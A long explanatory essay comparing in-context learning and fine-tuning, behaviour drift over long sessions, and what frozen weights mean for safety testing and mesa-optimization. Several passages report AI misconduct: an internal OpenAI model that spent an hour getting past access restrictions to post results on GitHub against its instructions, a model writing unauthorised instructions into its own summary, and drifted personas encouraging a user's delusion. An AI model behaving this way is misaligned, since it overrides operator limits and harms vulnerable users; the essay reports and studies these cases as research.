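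The advantage of learning in context has limits. Replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense words made the model much less accurate in context. A smaller, 8-billion-parameter version of Gemini did worse in context than after fine-tuning on some tests, including syllogisms. On a made-up procedure resembling differentiation in calculus, learning in context worked better with few examples, but only fine-tuning kept improving as the number of examples grew.

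*Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* reports a different result for artificial languages, using a test in which a model has to give valid strings a higher probability than invalid ones. Fine-tuning did better on strings like those in the examples, and the two methods did equally well on other strings. Results varied much more from model to model with in-context learning than with fine-tuning.

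Lampinen and colleagues removed most of the disadvantage of fine-tuning by adding to the training data. They put the training documents in the model's context and had the model write out rephrasings, reversals and other conclusions, which they added to the original documents. Fine-tuning on the larger set often did better than in-context learning. The added sentences contained no new facts, since they followed from the originals. So the weights could hold the reversed facts, but ordinary training steps did not produce them, and the model had to derive them in context first.

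### Capacity, cost and forgetting

*When Thoughts Become Memory*, which provided the notation for prompts and fine-tuning at the start, also measures both in the same unit. The gain from a memory is the number of bits by which it makes the correct answer less surprising. If the answer's probability rises from 1/8 to 1/2, the gain is 2 bits. *When Thoughts Become Memory* proves that for both kinds of memory the average gain is

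$$
\mathbb{E}[\text{gain}] = I(Q; Z) + \text{prior repair} - \text{decoding loss}
$$

Here $I(Q;Z)$ is the information that the memory $Z$ holds about the answer $Q$. Prior repair is the benefit of correcting the model's general expectations, for example about which labels are possible. Even examples with random labels can provide this benefit, which is why they help, according to the paper. Decoding loss is how far the model's prediction falls short of the best one it could make from $Z$.

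An ordinary key-value cache keeps everything in the context, so if the data fit there, a prompt can fall short only through decoding loss, and fine-tuning can do better only by using the data better. In one test, on air pressure around aircraft wings, a trained model beat an in-context learner in every run with 128 wing designs, but the in-context learner did better in two of three runs with 32 designs. These were specialised models, not language models, but the pattern resembles the one Lampinen and colleagues found for their made-up procedure.

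A cache grows with each new document, whereas fine-tuning changes weights that already store old knowledge. Fine-tuning can therefore cause catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material destroys earlier abilities. According to Transformer, researchers first saw this in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and there is some evidence that it is worse in larger language models. A common remedy is to mix old data with the new. A prompt can interfere with other material in the same context, as the experiments with mixed functions and stories showed, but it doesn't change the weights.

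A prompt also adds a cost to every question, while fine-tuning costs most at the start. Kimi K3's price for text whose state is already on the server is $0.30 per million tokens, so a 500,000-token manual adds $0.15 to each question. If fine-tuning on the manual cost $300 and worked equally well, it would pay for itself after 2,000 questions.

An operator who finds an error in the manual can correct the text and have the model read it again. After fine-tuning, restoring a saved copy of the weights removes everything the model has learned since that copy was made, not just the error. To remove only the error with certainty, the operator has to retrain from the saved copy on corrected data. *Learning to Remember* (2026), a survey of memory in language models, describes edits to the weights as longer-lasting than a cache but often less transparent and harder to make safely.

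### How training on long contexts affects the weights

The two kinds of learning also compete during training. If the context already contains the answer to a training question, the model can lower its loss by copying it, so training does less to store the answer in the weights. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Information Abundance Paradox*, tested whether models trained this way perform worse when the context is missing.

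Researchers pretrained models with 20 million to 750 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of long books, changing only the context length. Scores on general language tests and on multiple-choice questions without supporting text peaked at a training context of around 2,048 tokens. The models predicted ordinary text best at around 8,192 tokens. Longer contexts made models of every size worse.

This experiment has several weaknesses. The largest model was tiny by current standards. The models with longer contexts used more computing power, though this should have helped them. More importantly, a model trained on short contexts may be better prepared for short test questions. Uzunoglu and colleagues found that the best training length depends partly on the length of the test items, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean the model stored less knowledge.

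Their second experiment avoids this problem by keeping the number of documents fixed. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on questions about health, economics, law and psychology. Each question came with eight documents, of which none, four or all eight were about the right subject. Models trained with more documents on the right subject did better when the test documents supported the correct answer, but they did worse with no documents and followed misleading documents more often.

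The effect also depended on which weights the researchers trained. In smaller Qwen3 models, training only the feed-forward networks made the models better at answering without documents and harder to mislead. Training only the attention layers had the opposite effect and helped the models make better use of supporting documents. This fits other evidence that feed-forward networks store much of a model's factual knowledge.

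According to a theorem in the paper, a longer context never raises the minimum amount of task information the weights need for a given accuracy, because a model can always ignore the extra text. The theorem does not show that real training reaches this minimum. The effect was also absent in some small artificial tasks, such as arithmetic with remainders.

Fine-tuning can damage in-context learning. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning* (Lee, Sohn and Lee, 2026) calculates this effect for a linear attention layer that first learns to fit linear functions from examples in the prompt. The layer is then fine-tuned to answer questions about one target function without examples. The table applies the paper's formulas to inputs of 16 numbers. It gives the avoidable error as a percentage of the error from always answering zero, and "many examples" means the limit of an infinitely long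 prompt.

| Training | Target function, no examples | Target function, many examples | Opposite function, many examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning all attention matrices | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Fine-tuning only the value matrix | 10% | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| The same, also practising with examples | 10% | 0% | 1% |

Fine-tuning all the weights makes the model answer perfectly without examples in the prompt, but destroys its ability to learn from such examples. Fine-tuning only the value matrix preserves most of its ability to do both. Lee and colleagues report experiments on real data that fit this general pattern.

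In *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*, Chan, Chen and colleagues (a different group from the one that tested rules and similarity) model this competition as a gate that selects between a predictor that uses the weights and one that uses the context. They use this model to explain why in-context learning can appear during training and later fade, as it did in the experiments with handwritten characters.

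### Turning context into weights

Engineers can also combine the two by letting a model learn from its context and then training the result into its weights. In context distillation, a frozen copy of the model, the teacher, reads a question together with the context $C$. The student, which starts as the same model, reads only the question. Training changes the student's weights to bring its predictions closer to the teacher's:

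$$
\min_{M'} \sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(\,p_M(\cdot \mid C, q_i)\;\|\;p_{M'}(\cdot \mid q_i)\,\big)
$$

$M$ is the teacher, $M'$ is the student and $q_i$ are the questions. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures the difference between two sets of probabilities and is zero when they are identical. The student imitates the teacher's answers rather than the text of $C$, so it can learn conclusions that the teacher drew from the text.

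Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cortex*, have the model itself write questions for which the context might be useful later. They add new units to the feed-forward networks and train only those, which provides new room for the information. They evaluate the result by how much of the context's benefit survives:

$$
\text{consolidation rate} = \frac{\text{score after training, no context} - \text{original score, no context}}{\text{original score with context} - \text{original score, no context}}
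$$

Zhang and colleagues taught a 14-billion-parameter model 50 changes of fact, one after another. Its consolidation rate, the share of the improvement from the context that remained after the context was gone, was 88.9%. At that rate, a model that scored 10% without the context and 90% with it would score 81% after the context was removed. The model also kept 99.8% of its original performance on other questions. AlphaEdit, an existing method for editing facts, had a consolidation rate of 22.7% and kept 96.0% of the original performance. Zhang and colleagues chose contexts that helped the model substantially, so the test did not measure how well their method handles the mixed material of everyday use.

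*Towards In-Parameter Memory Augmentation for Large Language Models* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) surveys many other ways to keep memory in parameters. A common one is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds the product $BA$ of two thin matrices to a weight matrix $W$. If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096 and the rank is 8, $B$ and $A$ together contain about 66,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in $W$. The operator can attach or remove $B$ and $A$ without changing $W$.

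Two methods in the survey are hard to classify if learning means training steps that change the weights. Doc2LoRA, like the exact conversion for linear attention, changes the weights without a training step on the text, because a second network turns a document into LoRA matrices in a single pass. GradMem, a form of test-time training, takes gradient steps while the model is in use, but these change only a few artificial tokens at the start of the input, and the model's weights stay frozen.

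Huang and colleagues count neither the text in a prompt nor an ordinary key-value cache as parameter memory. They exclude the cache because the model produces it just by processing the prompt, whereas parameter memory has to come from a separate acquisition procedure. But they include the keys and values that prefix-tuning finds by gradient descent. Attention uses both kinds of keys and values in the same way, so under their definition only the origin of the keys and values determines whether they count as parameter memory.

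Google Research's *The sleep framework* (October 27, 2026) proposes making this transfer a regular phase, by having a language model alternate between taking in text and "sleeping". *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) describes two stages of sleep. First, the model activates new parameters in its slow-changing parts and trains them to reproduce what its faster-changing parts have picked up. Then it "dreams" by generating its own practice material and using reinforcement learning (training by reward) to improve on it.

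Behrouz and colleagues call in-context learning a successful form of continual learning that is limited to the context window. Like Transformer, which uses an example from *Memento*, they compare a model without sleep to a patient who can't form new lasting memories. They report that sleep helped in tests of new facts, few-shot learning, long texts and continual learning, though they were testing their own method.

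### Can a long context replace weight updates?

People disagree about whether models need such methods. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, wrote in June 2025 that language models' lack of continual learning was a "huge huge problem" and did not expect a solution within the next few years. According to the publication Transformer, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with him several months later. But in August 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called continual learning "another of those problems that is not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026.

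These positions are hard to compare because Amodei and Douglas don't say in their remarks whether the weights have to change. A model that remembered a year of work in its context might satisfy Douglas, but not anyone who uses Transformer's definition of learning. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, judges by behaviour and expects that scaling up existing systems will produce something indistinguishable from the way people learn. As of late October 2026, Google Research still described deployed language models as "largely static".

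Patel's essay of June 2026, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, first makes the case for long contexts. By his estimate, models in training use data about a millionth as efficiently as people do, but the cost of training is spread over billions of sessions. How well a model learns within a session therefore matters more, and this has been improving. Employers often say that a new employee needs six months to become productive. If those six months fitted into the context, the model would not need to change its weights.

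An employee who reads, hears and writes 50,000 tokens a day would process 6.25 million tokens in six months (125 working days), more than six times the context of most leading models. Full attention over that much text takes about 40 times as many comparisons as over a million tokens. Linear attention avoids this growth, but it blurs or overwrites some of what the model has read.

Patel then argues that learning has to return to the weights. He calls a cache that grows with every user "not scalable", and thinks that compression, which people's memories rely on, helps a learner to generalise. The experiments support this only in part. The small transformers that Chan and colleagues trained followed rules more when the information was in their weights. But Gemini generalised better from its context than from fine-tuning, and fine-tuning helped it more only after it had worked out the implications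 of the text. Compression into the weights may help, but ordinary fine-tuning doesn't reliably produce the kind of compression Patel has in mind.

Patel also quotes Amodei's suggestion that models get worse in long contexts because companies train them on shorter contexts than they later serve. He takes this as a hint that skills from short tasks don't carry over to long ones, though he admits he may be reading too much into it. A simpler reading is that companies could fix the problem by training on longer contexts. But if the results of Uzunoglu and colleagues hold for large models, that training might also leave the models knowing less when the context is missing.

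Patel defines continual learning as updating the weights from deployment, but he doesn't deny that a model learns in its context. He complains that such learning is "ephemeral" and is wasted unless it reaches the weights. He estimates that an AI company uses 30–50% of its computing power to run models for users, and none of that work improves the model. A longer context could help one assistant remember one job, but it would not pass on what millions of other copies had learned in theirs. To share that knowledge, the company would have to collect it from the copies and either train it into shared weights or put it into every copy's context.

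## How far does behaviour shift over a long session?

If an assistant learned a job over six months in its context, as Patel imagines, that context would also contain its users' opinions, its own mistakes and whatever it had read. All of this can affect later answers, even to questions unrelated to the job.

After a day of working on a company's software, a model may follow the company's naming rules without a reminder, which is useful adaptation. It may also agree more readily with political views that its user mentioned in passing, although nobody asked it to. Researchers call this kind of unrequested change drift. The model's work may also degrade, so that it overlooks a requirement it would have met in a fresh conversation.

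Adaptation, drift and degradation each need a separate comparison. If the model has adapted, it does the session's task better with the context than without it. To detect drift, an experimenter asks questions unrelated to the task before and after the session. To test for degradation, the experimenter gives a fresh copy of the model the same information in a single message and compares its performance with that of the model in the session. Frozen weights make these tests cleaner than they would be with people, because the experimenter can save the cache and put each question to a separate copy of the session. The experimenter also needs to repeat each question several times, because a model that picks its tokens at random can change its answer even without a session in between.

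### Opinions and actions

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models a question, had them talk or read, and then asked the question again. They recorded stated beliefs, such as whether a model supported gun control, and actions, such as which tool it chose when each choice implied an opinion.

In the debates, two models argued opposite sides of 30 moral dilemmas and 30 questions about whether to answer a risky request. In the reading condition, models read political texts of up to 80,000 words and then answered 51 survey questions. In a third condition, they researched the topics on the web. The table gives the percentage of answers or actions that changed.

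| Model | Debate: beliefs | Debate: actions | Reading: beliefs | Reading: actions | Research: beliefs | Research: actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 40.6 | 13.5 | 10.1 | 1.7 | 9.9 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9 | 40.0 | 18.4 | 17.8 | 10.6 | 14.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 23.9 | 12.2 | 9.1 | 10.1 | 8.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 17.8 | 6.7 | 15.6 | 5.3 | 10.8 |
| Grok 4 | Not tested | Not tested | 27.2 | 23.3 | 10.8 | 24.7 |
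| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not tested | Not tested | 13.0 | 25.6 | 9.5 | 23.6 |

When another model tried to persuade GPT-5 by giving it relevant facts, 72.7% of GPT-5's stated beliefs changed. Most changes in stated belief came in the first few of ten rounds, but changes in action kept growing as the conversation went on. Web research had less effect than reading, probably because the research program kept only short excerpts and summaries in the context.

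These percentages overstate drift because they count changes in both directions. Conservative texts raised GPT-5's share of conservative answers by 7.2 points, and progressive texts lowered it by 1.4. Both shifts are much smaller than the 13.5% of answers that changed, so many of the changes must have cancelled out. Some may just be the variation that comes from asking the same question twice. GPT-OSS-120B changed between 22.8% and 24.4% of its stated beliefs with each of the five persuasion techniques its opponent used. Such similar rates would be odd if the arguments caused all the changes.

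A model that changes its answer after hearing a good argument has adapted, so a change of opinion isn't necessarily drift in the bad sense. Claude often refused the risky requests, and Geng and colleagues note that this made it more likely to convince its opponent that a request was harmful. We can't tell from the shift rate alone whether the argument was good.

In the reading experiment, Geng and colleagues took ten of the questions and masked the sentences most closely related to each topic. Grok 4 had changed 90% of its answers after reading three conservative texts, and it still changed 90% with 200 of these sentences masked, so its new answers didn't depend on them. They attribute the shift to the general framing of the texts, but they selected the sentences by similarity of meaning, which may miss some relevant evidence.

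### A formula for the shift

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Eric Bigelow and colleagues describe such a shift as Bayesian updating between two concepts, the model's usual character and a different one. They used sets of 1,000 yes-or-no questions about whether the model would say a given statement. Each set had a character behind it, such as a narcissist or someone who believes that life has no meaning. The context contained up to 128 questions with that character's answers, and the researchers measured the probability that the model would answer the next question in the same way:

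$$
p = \sigma\left(b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}
$$

$N$ is the number of answers in the context. The constant $b$ is the logarithm of the prior odds, which is negative for a character the model rarely adopts. $\gamma$ sets how much evidence each answer adds. The exponent makes later answers count for less, as in the formula that Wurgaft and colleagues fitted to training steps.

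With the invented values $b=-4$, $\gamma=0.5$ and $\alpha=0.5$, the probability develops as follows:

| Answers in the context | 0 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of answering in character | 2% | 12% | 24% | 50% | 84% | 98% |

Evidence accumulates steadily over a session, but the behaviour changes little at first and then quickly. A test after 16 answers would therefore show little of the change present after 128.

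For Llama 3.1 8B, the fitted formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's probabilities on data left out of the fit. The formula also accounted for the effect of adding a vector to the activations, which raised or lowered $b$ and so shifted the whole curve. Bigelow and colleagues found the same pattern in a task where models had to learn permuted sentiment labels, so the same formula describes both an unwanted change of character and a useful new skill. But their main comparisons used only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and every answer in the context supported the same behaviour, whereas the evidence in an ordinary session is mixed and unlabelled.

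The characters in these experiments answered the same kind of question throughout. Drift would be broader if examples of one narrow fault changed behaviour in unrelated areas. Geng and colleagues compare their results to a 2025 finding by Betley and colleagues that narrow fine-tuning can have this effect. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) cites a paper by Nikita Afonin and colleagues, who claim in its title that examples in a prompt can do the same. If that claim holds, the broad effect doesn't require a change to the weights.

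### Drift from the assistant character

A chat model's usual character, the helpful assistant, comes largely from training after pretraining. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), a project of Anthropic and its fellows programme, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues looked for this character in the activations of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play up to 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged its activations for each role. They defined the assistant axis, a direction $v$, as the average activation for the ordinary assistant minus the mean of the role averages. The product $\langle h, v\rangle$ measures how assistant-like an activation vector $h$ is.

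The researchers tracked this number through conversations of up to 15 turns, with another language model playing the user. They ran 100 conversations on each of four subjects. In conversations about coding and writing, all three models stayed within the assistant's normal range. The models moved well away from that range when the simulated user talked about emotional problems or pressed them on whether they were conscious.

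A further analysis of 15,000 user messages suggests that a model's position on the axis depends mostly on what the user has just written, rather than on the length of the session. The content of the latest message accounted for 53–77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but for only about 10% of the variation in how far it moved from the previous reply. In one conversation, Qwen began by playing a broker of inside information, and ordinary requests for explanations brought it back to the assistant's range. It then refused the next harmful request in about half of the reruns.

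Long conversations can still matter, because each message follows from the ones before. To separate the effect of the last message from that of the earlier conversation, an experimenter could send the last message of a drifted conversation to a model with an empty context. If the reply is as far from the assistant character as the reply in the original conversation, the last message alone is enough to explain that distance.

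Some of the replies far along the axis were dangerous. Llama endorsed a simulated user's wish to leave the world behind, and Qwen told another, whose family was worried, that they were not losing touch with reality. To test whether the activations contributed to this, Lu and colleagues replayed the same user messages while holding activations within the normal range:

$$
h \leftarrow h - v\,\min\big(\langle h,v\rangle-\tau,\; 0\big)
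$$

If $v$ has length one, $\langle h,v\rangle$ is 2 and the threshold $\tau$ is 5, the formula adds $3v$ to $h$, which raises the product to 5. It leaves values above 5 unchanged. With this limit, Qwen no longer encouraged the delusion, and Llama recognised the signs of distress. On a separate set of prompts that ask a model to play a harmful character, the limit cut harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability. The character shift therefore helped to cause the bad replies. The evidence comes from simulated users and from older models without reasoning training.

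### Tasks revealed over several turns

A model's performance can degrade after just two messages. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, took 600 complete instructions from existing tests and divided each into pieces that a simulated user revealed over several turns. In one, the model must work out how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. The correct answer is five hours, because he gains only 12 snowballs an hour after melting. A model that answers before it reads about the melting, when the answer appears to be three hours, has a wrong answer in its context when the last piece arrives.

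Across six tasks and 15 models, scores were on average 39% lower when the instruction came in pieces. Rewording doesn't explain this, because models that received all the pieces in a single message kept 95% of their original score. For two of the models, the researchers also tried restating the information:

| How the model received the instruction | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
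| All pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, with all pieces repeated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| One piece per turn, with earlier pieces repeated every turn | 61.8 | 65.3 |

GPT-4o scored 14 points lower when a message repeating all the pieces of the instruction came at the end of the conversation than when it saw that message alone, so the earlier conversation must have lowered its score. Laban and Hayashi found that models tend to guess missing details, give an answer too early and then build on it. Models can repeat their own mistakes through the same mechanism that lets them use examples.

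The researchers ran every conversation ten times to separate lost ability from inconsistency. A model's 90th-percentile score on an instruction, which represents a good run, fell by only 16% on average. The gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points. The models could usually still solve the problem, but not dependably. Removing the randomness from token selection didn't help much, since GPT-4o's gap was still about 30 points.

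Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, agree that the models haven't lost ability, but they blame the decline on a gap between what users mean and what models take them to mean. Whichever explanation is right, the user can often recover the lost performance by starting a new conversation and putting everything into the first message. Laban and Hayashi tested models from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the decline may differ in current ones.

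### Conduct that appears late

Models now work alone for hours or days, far longer than any of these conversations. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model designed for such work that the company used internally. It behaved in ways that existing tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access to it. In one run, the model was told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the rules of the public contest it was working on required posting them on GitHub. The model spent about an hour looking for a way past restrictions on outside access, then published the results on GitHub.

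It is tempting to call this drift, but late conduct doesn't require any change in the model's tendencies. If a model has a constant probability $r$ of an unwanted action at each step, the probability of at least one in $n$ steps is

$$
1-(1-r)^n
$$

If a behaviour has a constant chance $r = 0.1\%$ of occurring at each step, the chance of seeing it at least once is 1% over 10 steps and 63% over 1,000. A short test would therefore usually miss the behaviour and a long run would usually reveal it, even without drift. Drift would mean that $r$ rises during the run. Testing for it means comparing the rate per step early and late in the run, in similar situations. OpenAI's post emphasises persistence. The model it describes kept trying to publish to GitHub, while earlier models gave up.

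The post does report that OpenAI's models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs, and that training a model to remember them kept it behaving as intended for longer, but it gives no figures. Lu and colleagues cite a similar result from Li and colleagues, in which characters set by an opening instruction faded within a few turns as the model's attention to that instruction weakened. In both cases the instructions were presumably still in the context, so keeping an instruction there doesn't guarantee that it will still have much effect.

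### When the session outgrows the context

When a session reaches the context limit, the simplest way to make room is truncation, which deletes the oldest text. If the program then rebuilds the cache from the remaining text, the deleted text can affect the model only through later text that it influenced, such as the model's own replies. Opening instructions and early corrections disappear unless somebody has repeated them.

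Truncating the context removes drift as readily as it removes adaptation. In the invented example above, cutting 128 in-character answers to the latest 32 would lower the probability of another in-character answer from 84% to 24%. Truncation can also prevent degradation, as in the experiment with Vicuna, where deleting the oldest stories kept accuracy stable.

A summary preserves whatever it puts into words, which can be enough for a rule. When O'Brien and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 72B on altered arithmetic, it did much better when told the rule than when given 512 examples, so a correct one-sentence summary could help more than the examples it replaced. But the model has to find the rule before it can write it down. A summary would mostly lose skills that depend on looking up similar examples, such as sorting bank messages into 77 kinds. It is less clear whether a changed opinion would survive,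 because a summary may record the conclusion of a debate without the arguments, and Geng and colleagues measured beliefs only immediately after the exposure.

Summaries also introduce errors. In *Context Language Models*, Shao, Shen and colleagues (2026) limited GPT-5.4 to 32,000 tokens and gave it up to 24 times that much input. When the program summarised old text, the model lost or invented details in two simple tasks, including keeping a Sudoku board up to date. The paper also cites a September 2026 OpenAI report in which a model wrote unauthorised instructions into its own summary. Those instructions affected its later work, so the summary itself introduced a shift in behaviour.

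Their alternative is to let the model edit its context. An ordinary language model can only add its output to the context $c_t$, whereas the new design lets it produce the next context itself:

$$
c_{t+1} = c_t \oplus f_\theta(c_t) \qquad\text{or}\qquad c_{t+1} = f_\theta(c_t)
$$

The context is a file that the model can edit with ordinary commands, so it can keep one passage word for word, shorten another and delete a failed attempt. In one run, a model coordinated several helpers by updating a status board 163 times, and its context stayed at 6,000 to 8,000 tokens. On a test of research across many documents, Qwen3.6-27B scored 59.4% when it edited its context this way, about six points more than with automatic summaries.

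*Editing as Language* (October 2026) gives agents a more restricted set of edits. An agent can delete, rewrite or add a numbered block of text. The editing commands don't stay in the context, so the model continues from the edited text without them.

When a model edits its own context, what it keeps depends on its judgement, which depends on its weights. Before reinforcement learning, the smaller Qwen3.5-9B scored six points lower when it edited its own context than with automatic summaries. Afterwards, the two methods scored almost the same, at 42.5% and 42.1%. Shao and colleagues also improved editing without training by placing written advice in the context, so a frozen model can learn in context how to manage its context.

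Deleted text still has some influence on the model unless the program recomputes the cache for everything that follows, as standard programs do. Shao and colleagues also tried keeping the old keys and values for all the remaining text, which cut computation by 35% with about the same accuracy. With this method, if a user's correction changed how the model encoded the next page, part of that change can remain after the correction is deleted, even though it isn't visible in the remaining text.

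## What follows from "the weights are frozen"?

Frozen weights alone don't guarantee that a model will behave tomorrow as it does today, that its developer's tests will still apply, or that a restart will fix whatever goes wrong. Some of these conclusions are correct, but each depends on a condition about the context, which does change.

### The same input gives the same probabilities

Let $c$ be everything the model has stored from its context, and let $q$ be a new question. A model with weights $\theta$ gives each possible answer $y$ the probability $p_\theta(y \mid c, q)$. Because the model is a fixed function, these probabilities are the same whenever $\theta$, $c$ and $q$ are the same, apart from rounding.

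The answers can still differ, because most programs pick tokens at random according to these probabilities. If a model gives "yes" a 90% probability and "no" 10%, two identical requests get different answers 18% of the time.

It is also hard to be sure that $c$ is the same. The program may have added hidden instructions, today's date, search results or notes from last week to the conversation the user sees. If the program keeps old keys and values after deleting text, as in one experiment by Shao and colleagues, two contexts with the same text can have different stored keys and values. To reproduce an answer reliably, an engineer needs the stored state, or all the text and edits that led to it.

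Frozen weights don't guarantee that behaviour stays the same through a session. Every message adds to the context $c$, so the same question has a different context at the end of the day than in the morning, and models' stated opinions and accuracy can both shift over a session. Behaviour does stay the same in a program that handles each request separately, such as a spam filter that clears the context after every email.

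### What survives the session

Once an operator discards the context, nothing carries over, provided that nobody has saved any text or cache from it.

Many products don't meet this condition. An assistant with a memory feature stores a user's preferences as text and loads them into the next session. The preferences aren't stored in the weights, but the assistant still follows them. Text can also return through systems that nobody designed as memory. A model that edits a company's internal wiki may find its own edits there a month later and treat them as the company's policy.

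### Do tests before release cover use?

In *Who should be held liable for the harms of self-evolving AI?*, a 2026 column in Mint, the lawyer Rahul Matthan writes that developers do all their safety evaluations before release because a model's weights will not change afterwards. If models began to update their weights in use, an evaluation would show only what a model could do on the day of the test.

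His main example is a method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which a language model writes training notes for itself and uses them to update its weights. A model with one billion parameters went from solving none of the puzzles in a test set to solving over 70%. Regulators who judge a model's abilities by its size or by the computing power used to train it would miss such a gain. Matthan adds that a model seems more likely to forget its safety training the more its weights change after release.

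Good arguments support his view. With frozen weights, the model that customers use has exactly the same weights as the one the developer tested. A tester who finds a dangerous answer can save the context, reproduce the problem and check whether a fix works for every copy. The tester can also load a long record of work at once instead of waiting months for a user to build it up. In principle, testers could get anything out of the model that users could get with text, and do so before users did. If each customer's copy changed its own weights, the models that needed testing would not exist until after release.

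The difficulty is that testers can only cover the contexts they try. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{500}$ possible prompts of just 100 tokens, so testers have to rely on samples. If $n$ independent tests produce no failure, the highest failure rate $r$ that is still plausible, at the usual 95% level of confidence, comes from

$$
(1-r)^n = 0.05, \qquad r \approx \frac{3}{n}
$$

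After 3,000 tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.1%, or 1,000 failures a day for a service with a million daily requests. That limit holds only if the tests are a random sample of actual use. It doesn't cover sessions that run longer than any test or contain documents that no tester had. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) lists longer running times and access to more memories among the differences between training and deployment that are very hard to remove.

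Abilities can also depend on the context. A tester who gave GPT-3 the inserted-character puzzle without examples would have missed most of the skill it showed when given a hundred. Matthan worries that a model trained continuously on a law firm's opinions could become very good at finding loopholes for criminals. But a long context can already hold many such opinions, and the developer is unlikely to have seen them. Training could probably add more than a prompt can, since extra examples in a prompt often stop helping on harder tasks. The prompt therefore poses a smaller risk, but of the same kind.

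A model's surroundings can also change. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the European think tank CERRE, describes a hypothetical hospital that links several AI systems. One estimates each patient's surgical risk, and another uses this estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm after the operation. A routine update improves the risk estimates for elderly patients. The alarm system may now perform worse, even though nobody has changed it, because its inputs differ from those it was tested on.

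So frozen weights make pre-release test results easier to interpret and reuse, but they don't make such testing sufficient. Matthan wants the companies that deploy continually learning models to be strictly liable for the harm they cause, while developers are responsible only for building guardrails that last. Part of the reason for this division applies to frozen models too, since the deploying company decides what goes into a long context.

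### Can a frozen model optimise?

Frozen weights also don't rule out optimisation during use, though people commonly conclude that they do because training did the optimising and training is over. Hubinger and colleagues explained in 2019 why this doesn't follow. They define an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possibilities, such as outputs or plans, for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented inside it. Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches for weights with a low loss. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle very well but isn't an optimizer, because the person who designed it did the searching.

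Training can produce a model that is itself an optimizer, which Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimizer. They call the training process the base optimizer and its criterion the base objective. The criterion the mesa-optimizer uses in its own search is the mesa-objective, which may differ from the base objective because no programmer writes it. For example, an agent might learn to find the door in mazes where every door is red. In a maze with blue doors and red objects, it may go to a door or to a red object. Freezing the weights would preserve whichever objective the agent had acquired, but it would not stop the agent from searching for ways to achieve it.

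The regression experiments provide some evidence of optimisation in frozen transformers, at least in small ones. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, extended them to models trained only to predict the next item in a sequence, which is closer to how language models learn. The sequences came from simulated systems in which each state $s_t$ leads to the next by a rule. The researchers' hypothesis was that a trained transformer fits a small model $\Phi$ to the sequence as it reads, by using gradients to reduce

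$$
L_t(\Phi) = \sum_{t'=1}^{t-1} \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert s_{t'+1} - \Phi s_{t'}\rVert^2
$$

For the sequence 1, 3, 9, a gradient step of size 0.05 from $\Phi = 0$ gives $\Phi = 0.05\,(3\cdot 1 + 9\cdot 3) = 1.5$, so the predicted next number is 13.5. Further steps bring $\Phi$ closer to 3 and the prediction closer to 27.

A gradient step of this kind needs each state together with the one before it. The researchers could read the previous state almost perfectly from the output of the trained models' first layer. They conclude that later layers carry out gradient-based learning, and they locate $\Phi$ in the transformer's short-term memory instead of its weights. However, all their data were synthetic.

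For large language models, the evidence is much weaker. *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, points out that naming the capital of Germany doesn't look like a problem gradient descent could solve. Something would first have to turn the question into mathematics, and the regression experiments don't show how a language model would do that.

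But a language model can also search without hidden gradient steps. Suppose a reasoning model writes down three travel plans, compares their costs because the prompt asks for the cheapest, and picks one. Hubinger and colleagues count planning algorithms as optimizers. If the written comparison determines the choice and the context counts as part of the system, this is optimization with frozen weights, and the user can change the objective by editing a sentence in the prompt.

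### Prediction error and goals

People disagree about whether the small transformers should be called "mesa-optimizers". *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, a forum post about the first regression results, drew opposing comments. One commenter, davidad, considered the results "strong empirical evidence that mesa-optimizers are real in practice". Another, nostalgebraist, replied that calling such a model an optimizer is vacuous if it can't adapt to a different objective, because any program can be said to optimise some function.

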